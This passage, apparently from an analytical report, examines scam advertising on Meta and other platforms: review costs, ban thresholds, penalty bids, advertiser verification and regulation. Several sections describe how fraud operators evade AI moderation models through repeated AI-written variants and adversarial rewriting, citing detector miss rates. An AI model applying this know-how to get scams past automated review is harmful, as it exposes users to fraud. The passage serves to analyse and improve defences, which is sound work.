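A platform can also limit how many rejected attempts it allows before it restricts an advertiser. With the earlier figures, a limit of five gives an operator who resubmits blindly a 23% chance of getting an ad approved. If the operator controls ten accounts that the platform cannot connect, they have fifty attempts again and a 92% chance. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the platform can link accounts.

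Meta did not block even a small advertiser until that advertiser had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, according to a 2024 document in the same Reuters reporting. If each flag had meant one rejected attempt, an advertiser would have had at least eight attempts before being blocked. Over eight attempts, the blind repeater in the table has a 34% chance of at least one pass, and the learner has an 88% chance.

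A stricter limit is hard on honest advertisers who test many versions, because one reviewer error can cause many rejections. If the reviewer mistakes a swimwear shop's photographs for sexual content, it may reject all 40 versions of one advertisement, and a limit of five rejections would shut down the shop's account over a single mistake. The platform could count rejections of near-identical versions as one, or have a person look at the account before restricting it. The limit is also hard on honest advertisers when rejections are vague. The advertiser with ten claims and no explanation has only a 30% chance of finding the forbidden one in three attempts.

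Delays make it harder for the operator to learn because they get fewer answers per day. If the platform holds back the advertisement, a shop may miss the weekend its sale was for. If it lets the advertisement run, people may lose money before the platform removes it. According to CERT Polska's figures, much of the damage from phishing happens in the first hour, so postponing the removal of a known scam is hard to justify. A delay makes more sense for new advertisers whose first advertisements look doubtful.

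The platform can instead vary which model or test it uses, so that an operator cannot practise against a single reviewer. Some evidence supports this. Kim and colleagues' generator lost much of its advantage against the organisers' detector. Texts that Jian and colleagues tuned against one leading model got past it 72% to 77% of the time, but got past another only about half the time. That rate is still high, so a second model would help but would not solve the problem.

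Variation can also make blind repetition more effective. Suppose a scam can fool only one of a platform's ten reviewers. If the platform picks a reviewer at random for every submission, an operator who submits the scam ten times has a 65% chance of reaching that reviewer at least once. If the platform picks one reviewer at random for the whole campaign, the chance stays at 10%. Platforms should therefore assign the same randomly chosen reviewer to everything they can link to one operator, and add more reviewers for doubtful cases. Honest advertisers would also have less reason to complain that the platform approved an advertisement on Monday and rejected the same one on Tuesday.

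### Retraining and appeals

Retraining raises a detector's score on the kinds of evasion it has seen, as Chang's and Kim's teams both found. It may do less against an operator who keeps adapting. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 items from a real moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless. After training, one model's miss rate under repeated rewriting fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the other two did slightly worse. The training items did not come from the adaptive attack, so a platform that keeps adding its latest failures as examples might get better results. Google's retrieval system makes this easier because staff can add an example without waiting for the next round of training.

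If the new training data contain many scams in a calm, professional tone and few honest advertisements in the same tone, the model may start to treat that tone as a sign of a scam and reject honest advertisements. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent a similar error by including neutral product descriptions that looked like advertising. For every scam it adds, a platform needs a similar-looking honest advertisement, and those it wrongly rejected in the past are a good source.

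Platforms find many of their mistaken rejections through appeals. Appeals also make a platform's other defences easier to tolerate, since a vague or mistaken rejection does less damage if someone corrects it the same day. According to PPC Land, Google announced in November 2025 that it was resolving 99% of advertiser appeals within 24 hours, a process that had once taken days or weeks. The figure doesn't measure how many of those decisions were right. Scammers can appeal too, and a detailed reply would give them the information that a vague rejection had withheld. A platform could have a person decide the appeal and explain the result fully only when overturning the rejection, but then an honest advertiser who had broken a rule would still not know which one.

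## What review and evasion cost

Most of the defences described so far make evasion more expensive rather than impossible, usually by forcing the operator to buy another account or write another version. Most also cost the platform money or drive away honest customers. A simple model of each side helps explain which costs matter most now that variants are almost free to produce.

### What an operator earns from one account

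Say that the operator of the fake investment scheme opens an account and submits variants until the platform closes it. The profit from that account is

m(p·g − v) − a.

The operator submits m advertisements before the account is closed, and p is the share that pass review. Each one that passes earns the operator g after paying for the advertising. Every variant costs v to make, whether it passes or not, and the account costs a. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with m = 10 and p = 20% throughout.

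| Case | g | v | a | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants written by hand | $20 | $5 | $30 | −$40 |
| Variants written by AI | $20 | $0.05 | $30 | $9.50 |
| AI variants, more expensive account | $20 | $0.05 | $50 | −$10.50 |
| AI variants, faster removal | $10 | $0.05 | $30 | −$10.50 |

Cheap variants turn a $40 loss into a $9.50 profit. The platform can turn that profit back into a loss by making accounts $20 more expensive, or by removing advertisements soon enough to halve what each one earns.

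The break-even price of a variant in this example is $1. Once variants cost less than that, further savings hardly matter, and going from 5 cents to nothing would add only 50 cents to the profit. The bigger effect of cheaper variants is that the reviewer has to stop a larger share of the advertisements to make the scheme unprofitable. The operator needs 40% of them to pass to break even with $5 variants, but only about 15% with 5-cent variants. A reviewer that stops 70% therefore makes the scheme unprofitable at $5 per variant but not at 5 cents.

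The model leaves out the website, the people who talk to victims and the accounts that receive the money. It also treats p as fixed, although the same text, if resubmitted repeatedly, would soon stop passing review.

The platform partly controls m through its limit on violations. If it closes an account at the eighth rejection and a fifth of the advertisements pass, the operator submits ten on average, as in the table. Eight was also Meta's minimum for blocking a small advertiser. With a limit of four, the operator would submit five on average and lose $10.25 on each account.

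### The price of a new account

Closing accounts works only if the next one costs something, and bare accounts cost very little. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of what sellers charge to verify a fake account on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reported in Euronews that prices in the index were as low as 8 cents. Over the year to July 2025, verification by text message cost an average of 10 cents for a British account and 26 cents for an American one. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, it cost $4.93.

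A bare account has no history and may be closed at its first flag, but it costs only 26 cents, so it can still be profitable. Suppose the operator submits only two advertisements before the closure, each with a 5% chance of passing. With the other numbers unchanged, the average profit is still $1.64 per account. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta over scam advertising. According to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint alleges that a banned advertiser needs only a new email address or phone number to come back.

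Some operators pay far more than 26 cents because they want an account that lasts. The resellers Horwitz used for his Reuters test charged up to $30 for accounts with special protection from Meta's enforcement. He planned to spend about $300 on the advertisements, which brought in well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen enquiries. If he spent the full amount, each enquiry cost about $8. A scammer who persuaded one of those people to deposit $500 would have covered the advertising and the account.

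### What a review costs

The platform's review costs depend on how many separate decisions it must make. If N variants fall into K clusters and each review costs r, the platform pays about rK when it can apply one verdict to a whole cluster and about rN when it has to review every variant.

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured r for short videos. They work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable content. Professional reviewers and six AI models judged 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for material such as drugs and military conflict. The human reviews cost $974, or 65 cents per video. The models cost between $25 and $459, or roughly 2 to 31 cents per video, and the cheap ones were about as accurate as the expensive ones. People scored 0.98 on F1, which balances precision and recall, and the models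 scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

One advertisement in the Rhode Island complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. If all 2,000 were in one cluster, a single human review could cover them for 65 cents at Zefr's prices. If no two versions matched, reviewing each one would cost about $1,300 with people or $37 with one of the cheaper models. Making the versions would have cost the operator $10,000 at $5 each, but only $100 at 5 cents each. At the lower price, human review of every version costs more than making them, while review by the cheaper model costs less.

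The platform also has to review everyone else's advertisements, so the savings are smaller than the prices suggest. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the best models in the test, had a precision of 87%, but more than half of the test videos contained the material it was meant to detect. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless videos. If it made errors at the same rates on a million advertisements of which 1% were fraudulent, it would flag about 180,000, and 95% of those would be honest.

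Having people check all the flagged advertisements would cost about $117,000, on top of $18,000 for the model. Together, that is about a fifth of the $650,000 it would cost to have people review every advertisement, but most of the money would go to checking honest ones. Levi and colleagues did not test fraud detection, and newer models may raise fewer false alarms.

Meta is quickly shifting review from people to AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that once went to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some kinds of content by the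 end of the year.

The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars. Meta denies that cost is the reason. It says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still remove harmless content and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change. Meta's result differs from Zefr's, but Zefr tested older models and judged them against the decisions of senior human reviewers. Cheaper review reduces fraud only if the platform uses some of the savings to review more advertisements or review them more carefully.

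How much review is worth buying depends on what a mistake costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, a later study mostly by people at Zefr, built a system that estimates how likely a model's verdict is to be wrong and sends doubtful cases to a person. A human review pays for itself if

(chance that the model is wrong) × (cost of an error) > (cost of the review).

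The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. If the human reviewer is always right, a review is then worthwhile only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. If a review costs 65 cents, as in the earlier study, an error costs about a dollar.

A dollar may be a reasonable estimate of the cost of an error that places an advertisement next to the wrong video. The researchers based the figure on the customers a company would lose through undetected errors, and a company could value a missed scam the same way. But if the estimate included a victim's loss of $100, a review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 0.65%.

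### When to ban an advertiser

The same reasoning gives a rule for bans. Let q be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, B the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place. A ban has an expected cost of (1 − q)B, because it does damage only if the advertiser is honest. Leaving the advertiser alone has an expected cost of qH. The platform should therefore ban when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which means when

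q > B/(B + H).

If leaving a fraudster on the platform is as bad as banning an honest advertiser, the threshold for a ban is a 50% probability of fraud. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

According to the documents obtained by Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems rated fraud at least 95% certain. In the formula, a 95% threshold implies that B is 19 times H, so Meta would rather leave 18 fraudsters in place than ban one honest business.

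Whether that is sensible depends on whose costs H includes. Suppose a wrongful ban costs $950 in lost business, and a fraudster who stays costs the platform $50 in complaints and legal risk. The threshold is then 95%. If the fraudster also takes $1,950 from victims and the platform counts that loss, H rises to $2,000 and the threshold falls to 32%.

Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would remove about 200 honest businesses, at a cost of $190,000. Leaving them alone would cost the platform only $40,000, but the platform and the victims together would lose $1.6 million. A better classifier would separate more of the honest businesses from the fraudsters, but the platform could already prevent most of the harm by lowering its threshold for bans.

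PPC Land puts victims' losses from fraudulent advertisements in Britain at about £200 million a year. Ofcom, the British regulator, counts these losses in its own calculations. Its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annex 8* (2026) explains how it estimated the benefits and costs of its proposed rules.

Wrongful bans are harmful too, and a single fault can cause many at once. In late 2025 a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of items Meta removed by mistake. A platform with a low ban threshold would need a quick and reliable appeals process for honest businesses it wrongly banned.

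### Charging suspected scammers more

From 2024, Meta also made advertisers who seemed fraudulent but fell below 95% pay more to win auctions for ad space on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's staff called this a "penalty bid".

The existence of a milder penalty changes what the 95% threshold implies. Suppose the higher price costs an honest advertiser b and leaves harm h from a fraudulent one. Meta should then choose a ban over the higher price when

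q > (B − b)/(B − b + h).

If penalty bids halve the harm and cost an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would, a 95% ban threshold implies that B is about 10.6 times H, instead of 19 times. A high ban threshold is therefore easier to defend if penalty bids work well.

Penalty bids could work by reducing g, the operator's profit on each advertisement that passes. Suppose each of these advertisements brings in $50 from victims and costs $30 to run, which gives the $20 in the table. If penalty bids raise the cost to $40, g is halved and the operator loses $10.50 per account. But an operator who takes $100 from victims per advertisement would still make $89.50 per account. Penalty bids are therefore likely to drive out the least profitable scams first and leave those that take the most from their victims. Meta also earns more from each advertisement the remaining scammers run.

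Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In the months after the launch, he said, tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Lower revenue makes it less likely that the bids were mainly meant to make money. Rhode Island argues in its complaint that a ban would have been better, and the test results don't settle that question.

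In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more, which is hard to explain as caution. Meta says it later cut ties. The address the company gave as its headquarters turned out not to exist.

Large spenders also had higher violation limits, and some could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the model, a limit of 500 would let an operator submit about 625 advertisements and make roughly $2,440 from one $30 account. Some difference in limits is legitimate, because an advertiser with 100,000 advertisements will attract more mistaken flags than one with 20. But a platform could allow for that by limiting the share of advertisements that break the rules, which would have caught Beijing Tengze. Meta disputes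 the overall picture that the leaked documents give.

### How much revenue Meta was willing to lose

In late 2024 Meta estimated internally that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. A narrower estimate, covering only ads with clear signs of fraud, was that users saw 15 billion of them a day. Those ads brought in about $7 billion a year, which works out to $1.28 per thousand views.

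According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Advertisements with clear signs of fraud would have brought in about $3.5 billion over the same period, so the limit was less than 4% of that income. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisements by mistake also counted toward the limit.

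Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of the other figures support him. Meta planned to cut scams and banned goods from 10.1% of its revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, which is almost 19 times the limit. In 2025 it also removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in a combined $67 million a month. At that rate, removing those four alone would have used up $135 million in just over two months.

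The limit and the target may also be compatible because another advertiser usually gets the space when a platform bans a scammer, so the platform loses only the difference between what the two pay. If the scammer was paying $10 and the next advertiser pays $9, the platform loses $1. At those hypothetical prices, Meta could remove $1.35 billion of scam advertisements before it lost $135 million. Reuters does not report whether Meta calculated the limit this way. Even if Meta did, a team that has to count lost revenue has a reason to leave its largest suspected scammers alone.

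Meta set modest longer-term targets of 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. If the estimates were accurate, Meta expected more than half of the problem to remain after three years of work. Stone says the estimates included many legitimate advertisements, in which case part of the remaining 5.8% would be harmless.

### Accounts that are harder to close

The protections that Horwitz's resellers offered came from the way Meta sells advertising in China. Chinese businesses cannot easily open ordinary advertising accounts, so Meta sells to them through 11 large agencies and pays the agencies a commission of about 10%. The large agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, and Meta often does not know who the final customer is.

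Flagged advertisements from the large agencies stay up until a person checks them, which can take days or never happen. Meta called the system "mistake prevention", and it does protect honest advertisers from false positives. But according to one internal document, the extra time was enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives".

In the model, such a delay raises g. If an advertisement earns twice as much because it runs longer, profit per account rises from $9.50 to $49.50. The operator could therefore pay up to $40 more for a protected account without being worse off. One of Meta's official partners advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension".

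The price of an account hardly matters to the largest advertisers who break the rules. In May 2025, Meta's staff examined a group of 800 accounts that had run $28 million of forbidden advertisements in the previous month, an average of $35,000 per account and more than a thousand times the resellers' fee. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. Raising the fee from $30 to $50 might stop the small operator in the table, but it would not deter these advertisers. They would lose far more if Meta paused flagged advertisements until someone had checked them, though that would also interrupt honest campaigns.

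Meta says that over 18 months it blocked or removed 46 million advertisements submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. It has ended its relationship with some agencies and, since early 2025, has paid lower commissions to those that bring in too many violations. The lower commissions give agencies a reason to screen their customers, but Reuters found little sign that many had changed their behaviour.

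### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China is the best available test of what Meta could achieve against banned advertising when it tried harder. Meta's advertising revenue from China was $18.4 billion in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19% of it came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Indicator cites an earlier internal study in which nearly 30% of the advertisements from Chinese advertisers broke at least one rule, although that figure is a share of advertisements rather than revenue.

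Meta set up a dedicated team with stronger enforcement tools, and the banned share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. At that year's revenue, that ten-point drop is worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" after Mark Zuckerberg became involved. Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the banned share was back up to about 16%.

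Stone says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He described the change as an instruction to "redouble efforts" against fraud everywhere instead of in particular countries, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). He also said the teams had doubled their targets for reducing scams.

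Meta had also reinstated 4,000 smaller Chinese agencies, which brought in $240 million a year. Half of that, $120 million, came from advertisements that broke the rules. Stone says that Meta stopped approving new agencies again in late 2024 because so many had misbehaved. But the rise from 9% to 16% is worth about $1.3 billion a year, so the reinstated agencies directly account for less than a tenth of it.

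The end of the crackdown is the most obvious explanation for the rest, but others are possible. Operators may have learned to get around the team's methods, in which case the share would have risen somewhat even if the team had stayed. Meta produced all three percentages itself and may have changed how it measured them. The fall is more informative than the rise. Meta removed about half of the problem in its worst market within six months, without any known breakthrough in detection, so at least that half had been preventable.

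The remaining 9% may have been harder, since it could include the operators best at varying and hiding their advertisements. It could also just be those the team had not reached before it closed.

### Inability or weak incentive

Meta attributes persistent fraud to organised criminals who keep changing their methods. Rewritten text and cloaked pages are hard to detect, which supports this explanation. Google and other platforms also have scams, so no company seems to have a complete solution.

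The other explanation is that Meta could stop more fraud but gains too little from doing so. A fraudster who stays on the platform harms it but also pays it for advertising. If that income is larger than the expected fines and damage to its reputation, H in the ban rule is negative for Meta, and the company loses money by banning even an advertiser it knows to be fraudulent.

Meta's staff made a similar comparison in November 2024. They estimated that scam advertisements with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to another document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act, according to the November document. Stone denies that this was the company's policy.

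Meta also argues that fighting scams is good for its business. Nathaniel Gleicher, a Meta executive, said this in an October 2026 interview, Money.pl's *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu* (2026), and denied that Meta limits what it spends on the work. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's work on advertising integrity and is now a critic, agrees that fighting scams is in Meta's long-term interest. He told Lazarus that if people stop trusting advertisements, all advertisers get less for their money.

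So far this has not visibly hurt Meta. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Horwitz told the BBC in September 2026 that a decade of scandals had not driven away the company's users or advertisers. It puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, up 27%. Revenue might have grown faster with fewer scams, but managers who have to meet a revenue target are unlikely to give much weight to a loss that doesn't show in the accounts. Indicator proposes that platforms give up the money they earn from scams, so that they would at least no longer gain from leaving a known fraudster in place.

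Comparisons with competitors also suggest that technical difficulty is not the whole explanation. An internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their work concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business reported that TikTok was stricter and that Google checked identities thoroughly. These are the impressions of fraudsters and people in the trade rather than measured rates, but they come from research that Meta did or paid for.

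Weak incentives better explain the fraud that Meta had already found. Leathern suggests that platforms drop the agencies with the highest violation rates. Meta could do this without better detection because it already measures those rates. When staff found the $28 million in forbidden advertisements in May 2025, one of them asked whether Meta would punish the partners responsible. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of it a month, but first wanted to check that the advertising growth staff did not object. Meta says these figures were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

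Technical difficulty probably explains more of the fraud that Meta has not found, and some of the fraud that returns after a ban. According to the same document, even the small closure in May was unlikely to have a lasting effect because the advertisers could soon move to other accounts.

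## Advertiser verification and platform liability

*Advertiser verification* means checking an advertiser's legal identity before accepting its advertisements. A language model can write a fake investment advertisement in many ways, but every version has to run from an account. A ban lasts only if the advertiser cannot return under another name. To buy most advertisements on Meta, a customer needs only an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Unless Meta checks those details, it cannot tell a returning scammer from a new business.

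In the earlier cost example, the operator made $9.50 from each $30 account, so an identity check would make the scheme unprofitable if it added more than $9.50 to the price of an account. The extra cost would have little effect on the largest rule-breakers, but they might still run out of names if the platform checks new advertisers against a list of everyone it has banned. In September 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked platforms to strengthen such blacklists and add related accounts to them, because scammers were mass-producing content with AI and changing accounts frequently.

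Much of the trouble at Meta starts with new accounts. A 2022 internal analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, according to documents described in Reuters stories that the Pulitzer Prizes republished. Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company routinely disables such accounts, some of them on the day they open.

### What the platform checks

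According to Meta (2026), an advertiser may have to verify its identity because of where its advertisements run, what they promote or whether it has broken rules before. The advertiser supplies evidence, the platform checks it, and in some countries users can see the result. In Thailand, the advertisers Meta selects must verify both who benefits from an advertisement and who pays for it (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Meta shows both names under "Ad info".

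Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, explains that Taiwanese law lets platforms choose how to verify advertisers based on risk, with methods ranging from a one-time password to a comparison with the advertiser's bank account. A one-time password proves little more than control of a phone or an inbox. A matching bank account is better evidence of identity because the bank should already have checked its customer.

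For investment advertisements in India, Meta asks for the advertiser's registration with the securities regulator. This is more useful than a name because it shows whether the advertiser is allowed to sell investments. Exempt advertisers can verify an identity or a business instead, according to Meta's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India* (2025).

Verified advertisers can still run scams. The Tech Transparency Project found 63 scam advertisers in Meta's political category, which has required an identity document since 2018. Meta had removed advertisements from all 63, so the weak point in these cases was what it did after a violation.

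### False, borrowed and hidden identities

Advertisers can use generative AI to forge verification documents as well as to write advertisements. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that advertisers there used AI tools to make fake documents in case Meta tried to verify their businesses. A platform that only looks at an image of a document is vulnerable to such forgeries, and can protect itself better by checking the details against a company register or a bank's records.

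Genuine documents can also mislead. The majority owner of Beijing Tengze, the large advertiser whose headquarters did not exist, also controlled several other companies. One of them had an active entry in the Chinese business register, but Reuters visited its address and found an empty office. The company had left in the spring of 2024 and was hiring social media advertising specialists again a few months later. If a platform bans a company without checking who owns it, the owner can advertise again through another company.

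A rented account's verification documents may all be genuine but identify someone other than the person running the ads. In February 2026, Meta said it had sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners over abusive services that included renting out trusted accounts and offering to restore banned ones. A check when the account opens cannot catch a later rental, so the platform would have to repeat it whenever the account's behaviour suddenly changed.

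Agencies create a similar gap, since Meta often does not know who its Chinese partners' final customers are. Taiwan's law is meant to close this gap by requiring platforms to disclose who published and who funded an advertisement, even if it arrived through an advertising network. Horwitz's test for Reuters is some evidence that this works, since Meta's system blocked him from targeting his advertisement at Taiwan or Singapore, both of which require verification.

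### The effect in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. Meta's response did not satisfy regulators, so Taiwan extended the requirement to all advertisers from January 2025. Before the wider rule, Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products.

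Meta found in internal tests that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the countries that required it, though Reuters does not report how long the tests ran. In another internal analysis, Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that means twice the total amount, blocking every unverified advertiser would have removed two thirds of the problematic advertising. The measured fall may have been smaller because some of those advertisers later passed the check, or because scams are only part of what Meta counts as problematic.

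The Taiwanese ministry reports much larger falls of 96% for investment scam advertisements and 94% for those that impersonate someone. But Taiwan introduced several other measures around the same time. The government built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, opened a website where citizens can report fraud, and formed partnerships with private groups to detect scams. The law also gives platforms 24 hours to remove an advertisement after an official notice.

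If verification removed 29 of every 100 scam advertisements, the other measures would have had to remove 67 of the remaining 71 to produce a 96% fall. The figures cover different kinds of advertisement and different periods, so they can't show precisely how much each measure contributed. They do suggest that verification was not the main cause, unless its effect grew well beyond what Meta saw at first, which is possible because a blacklist becomes more useful as it gets longer. The ministry's percentages also depend on how well it could find scams, and some operators may have learned to avoid its scanner.

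### Advertisements that move to other countries

Some of the scams that Taiwan blocked ran in other countries instead. Advertisers often choose several countries at once and let Meta's system divide the budget. When the system cannot show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it automatically spends the money showing them in the other countries. A March 2025 document said that Meta's revenue had moved to the remaining countries and that "this would go for harm as well".

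If a scammer's budget buys 1,000 views a day, 100 of them in Taiwan, then after the rule Taiwan gets none and the other countries get about 1,000 instead of 900. If advertising is cheaper in those countries, the same money buys even more views. A fall in scam advertisements in one country can therefore benefit its residents but do little to reduce fraud worldwide. Reuters does not report what share of the blocked advertisements moved, only that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue.

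Meta's staff concluded that enforcing verification in only some countries would mostly move scams to others. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in those countries would then probably crack down too. Stone could not determine whether Zuckerberg had received the notes.

At present, a scammer who fails the check in Taiwan can advertise to Brazilians instead. A worldwide rule would remove that option on the platform, so more of the local fall would become a global one. But it would also give blocked advertisers a stronger reason to forge documents or rent verified accounts. The 29% from the tests may therefore be too high or too low as a forecast for a global rule.

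### What verification would cost Meta

According to the documents, Meta could introduce universal verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates. It estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified could also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024.

Some of the revenue Meta would lose by requiring verification comes from scammers, and the rule is meant to eliminate that revenue. Only the revenue lost from honest advertisers who could not or would not complete the check should count against verification. The documents do not separate the two amounts.

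Meta also got a quote of at least $20 per advertiser from a company that verifies advertisers for Google. One document described this as too expensive, but Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process was too slow, regardless of the price. Meta sells businesses a verified badge and better customer support for up to $349.99 a month, and managers also feared that fewer would pay if every advertiser had to be verified.

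Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best with other tools that have a greater effect. The tests support the first point, since even a 29% fall would leave 71% of the scams. But they are a poor reason to reject verification, because few single measures could be expected to do much better. Meta staff wrote in November 2024 that such checks were widely seen as effective against scams. The company considered adopting universal verification voluntarily and planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, but postponed and then cancelled the announcement.

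The documents describe a "reactive only" policy, under which Meta accepts universal advertiser verification only where the law requires it. Staff wrote a playbook for other countries, in which Meta offers regulators a voluntary scheme about a year before an expected law and asks for time to let it work. After six months, Meta makes verification compulsory for new and risky advertisers. If a country still requires universal verification, the playbook recommends asking for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

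### How many advertisers are verified

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify everyone, and Meta is now expanding its own programme. Their published figures measure different things.

| Company and date | What the share measures | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Advertisements users saw | Over 90% |
| Google in Australia, 2025 | Advertisements users saw | 98% |
| Meta, 2024 | Advertising revenue | 55% |
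| Meta, March 2026 | Advertising revenue | 70% |
| Meta, target for the end of 2026 | Advertising revenue | 90% |
| Meta, November 2026 | Advertisers | 50% |

The first Google figure comes from PPC Land's *Google's 2025 ads safety report* and the second from Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Reuters describes Google's 90% as a share of advertisers, which would be a greater achievement. The last figure comes from Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, quoted in Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). That figure may refer only to Türkiye.

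Large companies account for most of the spending, so a platform can meet a verification target based on revenue while leaving most of its advertisers unverified. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 advertisers bring in 90% of its revenue, verifying those 100 is enough to meet Meta's target. The other 900 would include the small, disposable accounts that a banned operator is most likely to open.

Meta says the tenth of its revenue that comes from unverified advertisers will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. A tenth of its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion is roughly $20 billion, nearly three times the $7 billion a year that Meta was earning from advertisements with clear signs of fraud. The exemption is therefore safe only if Meta can reliably distinguish low-risk businesses from scammers posing as them.

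Google's experience also suggests that high verification coverage does not end the problem. Google still suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity in 2025. It does not report how many of them had passed verification, which would be a good test of how much verification achieves.

### Rules in Taiwan, Singapore and Britain

Taiwan enforces its law through fines and liability. According to Meta's staff, regulators warned the company of a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the total fines would exceed Meta's profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

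The fines Taiwan imposed were much smaller. The first, in May 2025, was NT$1 million for two advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them. The next month, Taiwan fined Meta NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 more cases, or about $22,000 per case (Taipei Times, 2025). TVBS News describes a further fine of NT$2.5 million after officials in Taipei reported 1,763 cases, of which 1,686 lacked proper disclosure and 77 had stayed up past the deadline. Meta had removed 95% of the material, and the fine covered the rest. In all of 2025, Meta paid about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million a year that rule-breaking advertisements had once brought in. The threat of much larger penalties evidently mattered more. The ministry's rules allowed fines of up to NT$25 million for missing the 24-hour deadline alone (Taipei Times, 2024).

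A platform that fails to meet its duties on suspected scams may also have to compensate victims, jointly with the advertiser. This could change its behaviour more than a modest fine, because the platform would then have to count victims' losses when it sets its ban threshold. In one internal analysis, Meta estimated that similar liability in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, compared with the $1 billion it expected in fines.

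Singapore requires verification too. Its police said in February 2024 that scammers had reached more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims through Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents, the government said it would broaden its verification measures, some of which require facial recognition to stop people from impersonating public figures. It also asked Meta for a formal explanation.

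Britain is further behind. The Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes duties on the largest services to tackle fraudulent advertising, but Ofcom was still consulting in 2026 on the codes that would detail those duties. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined.

### The European Commission's findings

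On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of views in the EU. According to the Commission, Meta did not properly assess known tactics, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments.

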